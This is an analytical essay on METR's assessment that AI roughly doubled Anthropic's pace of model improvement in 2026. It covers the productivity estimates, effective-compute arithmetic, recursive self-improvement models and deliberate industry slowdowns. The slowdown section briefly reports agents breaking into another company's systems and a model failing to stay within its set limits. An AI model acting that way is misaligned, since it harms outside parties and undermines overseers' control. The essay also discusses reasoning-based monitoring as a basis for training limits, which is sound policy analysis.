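Anthropic reported in the summer that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, argued that this implied a researcher's total output had more than doubled, even though coding is only part of the job. If coding accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's work, then under a standard economic formula, eight times the code multiplies total output by the cube root of eight, which is two. If coding accounts for only a fifth, the formula gives 1.5.

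Kwa assumed that each line of code was as useful as before, which is doubtful because agents can easily write longer code than a person would. The study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang had also found that much more coding activity led to only modestly more software. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's modelling.

Self-reports have a similar weakness. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates were that their work had become 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because people can do low-value tasks faster, or do tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

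Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the company as a whole would work only about 1.8 times as fast. The unchanged half might consist of waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which one to run next.

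Anthropic had already relied on such a survey in its February risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and said the argument did not account for how much AI might speed up research before it could fully automate that research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Better evidence came from inside Anthropic, where METR staff examined records and interviewed about 15 employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, the amounts of compute used in training, the history of improvements in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and counts of code and staff. They also met often with two Anthropic specialists in measuring research speed. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*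 on 5 November.

METR uses "pace" to mean the rate at which Anthropic's models get better at well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can mark. It measured this with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Based on everything they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

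| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 times |
| METR, from index scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

In September Anthropic concluded that there was no sustained doubling. METR's higher figure comes partly from newer data that included unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Without them, Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump on an otherwise steady trend. Outsiders who saw no acceleration may have read the public scores correctly and still been wrong about Anthropic. But since adding a few models changed the result this much, adding a few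 more could change it again.

METR was confident that a surge in chips could not explain the acceleration, because Anthropic's training compute had kept growing but no faster than before. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. This guess is much less certain than the measurement of the pace.

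METR listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. The index also favours tasks that a machine can mark. But the index had sometimes understated growth in models' real-world abilities, and some growth rates had recently risen again.

### What Anthropic kept from view

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that Anthropic also withheld its estimate of how much progress came from basic advances in algorithms and how much from better training methods. Anthropic did not let METR assess how the company divided research compute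 between making models more capable and making them safer.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". The argument is reasonable if the causes are techniques that competitors could copy. It is less convincing for the division of compute between capabilities and safety, which would reveal the company's priorities but not how to train a model.

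Readers of the report therefore have to trust METR. Two reasons to do so are that it takes no payment from the companies it studies and that its team had not expected to find a large acceleration. Anthropic had mixed interests. It was about to sell shares, and investors like rapid progress, but evidence of runaway research also invites regulation. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

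METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with the internal data and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

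### Did Anthropic pass its own test?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the project, thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Whether METR's central estimates support this depends on how strictly one interprets "attributable to AI".

If the pace of improvement has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level, just short of a doubling. With an 80% share, AI alone would double the pace only if the total reached 2.25 times the old level. At the ends of METR's range, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.2 or 2.6 times the old level.

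The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the company has crossed the threshold. The word "sustained" is also hard to apply, because METR had one year of data after October 2025 and believed that AI became the main cause only during that year. A cautious company would assume that a result this close has crossed the threshold, because it will learn the true answer only after the risks have arrived.

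### Faster research and faster models

News reports described METR's finding as a doubling in the pace of research, but the index measures the models' progress. The two can differ a lot because models also improve when developers buy more chips.

Developers often multiply training compute by the efficiency of their methods to get a single figure, called effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Both growth rates are assumptions, and estimates of efficiency growth are especially uncertain.

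Now suppose that AI doubles the speed of research into better methods. Two years' worth of improvements arrive in one year, so efficiency grows by 3 × 3, or ninefold. Compute still grows fivefold, and the total is 45-fold. This sounds like three times the progress, but model ability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the fair comparison is

log 45 / log 15 = 1.41

Although research has become twice as fast, the models improve only 1.4 times as fast. For the models to improve twice as fast without compute growing any faster, effective compute would have to grow 225-fold a year (15 × 15). Efficiency would then have to grow 45-fold a year, which requires research about 3.5 times as fast as before.

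| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Model progress if research doubles in speed | Research speed needed to double model progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 1.4 times as fast | 3.5 times |
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.5 times as fast | 3.0 times |
| 5 times | 10 times | 1.6 times as fast | 2.7 times |

This makes METR's result more surprising than the headlines suggested. On the first row's assumptions, if Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast and compute did not speed up, the rest of its research must have become more than three times as productive. METR's staff had made a similar point. Because progress depends on compute, and because ideas bring diminishing returns, they would have expected a marked acceleration to need a remarkable increase in something else.

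AI may have provided that increase. Alternatively, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may have raised the index more than it improved general ability, in which case the research sped up by less. Post-training is also hard to express as effective compute, because a good set of training problems can greatly improve a model with little compute. Most of the evidence that would distinguish these explanations, such as the history of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, is redacted from the report.

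### Can the loop sustain itself?

AI research might level off at a faster pace, for example twice the old speed, or each better model might speed up work on the next one so much that progress keeps accelerating. Tom Cunningham and colleagues modelled these two possibilities in a paper. In July 2026, METR published an introduction to it, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Parker Whitfill and Cunningham examine whether feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

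People usually frame this as a question of whether research grows faster than the problems get harder. In a laboratory where AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed, each doubling of efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling would take more work. If the first doubling took eight months, the time needed for later ones would depend on how quickly the work got harder.

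| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months |

Progress keeps accelerating only in the top row. In the bottom row, progress slows even with full automation, unless the laboratory keeps buying chips. Experiments also need their own compute, so twice as many AI researchers may not get twice as much done.

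Ramez Naam thinks the real situation is like the bottom row. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. As a simple illustration, if each point of improvement led to a further 0.1 to 0.2 points through better research, a first gain of 10 points would grow to a total of between 11 and 12.5 points before the effect died away. If each point led to another full point, the gains would continue indefinitely.

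Naam expected progress to be incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and did not predict a plateau. But he argued that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

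He wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Within six weeks, METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. This does not refute him, since a doubling is not a runaway, but it is hard to reconcile with a very weak feedback loop if AI really caused most of the increase. His argument about diminishing returns holds up better. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the project.

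### The reaction to METR's report

Some people who follow AI closely had greatly underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected it to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Todd himself had written in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Mowshowitz changed his view only a little, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing for months. He calculated that events were now several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario that had predicted faster progress for 2025 than actually occurred.

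OpenAI explained its own acceleration differently. In his November essay, Jakub Pachocki attributed the steep fall in training loss more to research and compute than to automation. METR had ruled out faster growth in compute at Anthropic and attributed most of that company's acceleration to AI. The two accounts may differ because the companies do, or because they measure progress differently. OpenAI's figures track pretraining loss, while Anthropic's index also reflects post-training, where a coding agent can quickly build new training tasks and grade the results.

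Pachocki expected this to change. He wrote that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's newest models, and that 2027 could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining. He reasoned by analogy with mathematics, where a model had suddenly begun to solve open problems once it reached a certain loss. On 20 November, news came that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Kahn reports that many in the field took this as a sign that such models could also greatly improve AI.

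Pachocki acknowledged a weakness in the analogy. A mathematician can check a proof by reading it or running a program, but testing an idea for training a better model takes experiments, and the most important ones need a great many chips for weeks. But he said researchers in his field have often missed simple ideas for years. A model that found several of these would help even if each one still had to be tested slowly.

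### When developers slow down on purpose

In 2026, forecasters could no longer safely assume, as they usually do, that AI developers will release the best models they can make. In August, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused most other work with its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

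On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed outside evaluators in each laboratory, an industry agreement and international cooperation, and immediately committed Anthropic to the evaluators. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, The Indian Express reports, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Anthropic has since reportedly delayed training until January.

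METR was measuring a doubled pace at Anthropic during the same weeks. This doesn't necessarily make Amodei's request hypocritical, because he was asking for a joint slowdown, and a laboratory that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a competitor. Anthropic did have competition. According to a post reproduced with Naam's essay, Noam Brown said that month that using AI to do AI research was OpenAI's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell.

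When laboratories deliberately delay releasing models, public scores can appear to plateau. Suppose the best public model gains 15 points a year on a capability index, and every laboratory then holds its next model back for three months. The best public score would rise by only about 11 points in the year of the delay. An investor who fitted a line to those scores would conclude that progress had slowed by a quarter, even though the laboratories could still improve models as quickly as before. If they later released the delayed models in quick succession, progress would appear to accelerate suddenly.

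Dated forecasts have the same problem. A forecaster might give a 60% chance that developers could build a system by the end of 2028, and a 25% chance that they would choose to delay it past that date. If the two are independent, the chance that the system appears on time is 45%. If it is late only because developers held back, critics who expected models to hit a wall would win their bets even though they were wrong about the cause.

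Observers could also mistake a lack of progress for deliberate restraint. A laboratory whose latest model had disappointed could call the delay a safety measure, and would have a strong motive to do so if it were preparing to sell shares. Chip use offers a partial check. A laboratory that was struggling to improve its models would keep using its chips for training and get little in return, while one that was holding back would leave some idle or turn them to other work. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased scores could report the difference directly if the laboratory let them publish their findings.

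### Limits tied to training loss

To make restraint measurable, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a level of training loss and commit not to go below it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a suitable milestone was a successor to today's monitoring method, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once developers met the milestone, they would set the next limit.

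A limit of this kind would need to come soon. At the rate METR's staff fitted to OpenAI's 2026 figures, a model's loss would take less than five months to fall from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects further new abilities, and would be below that range after about six.

Laboratories would first have to make their figures comparable, which Pachocki thinks they could do if they wanted to be open. A harder problem is that reasoning improves a model's abilities without lowering its pretraining loss, as it did at OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025. Laboratories that stopped at an agreed loss could still improve their models with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Pachocki therefore suggested basing the limits on other measurements as well, but did not say which.
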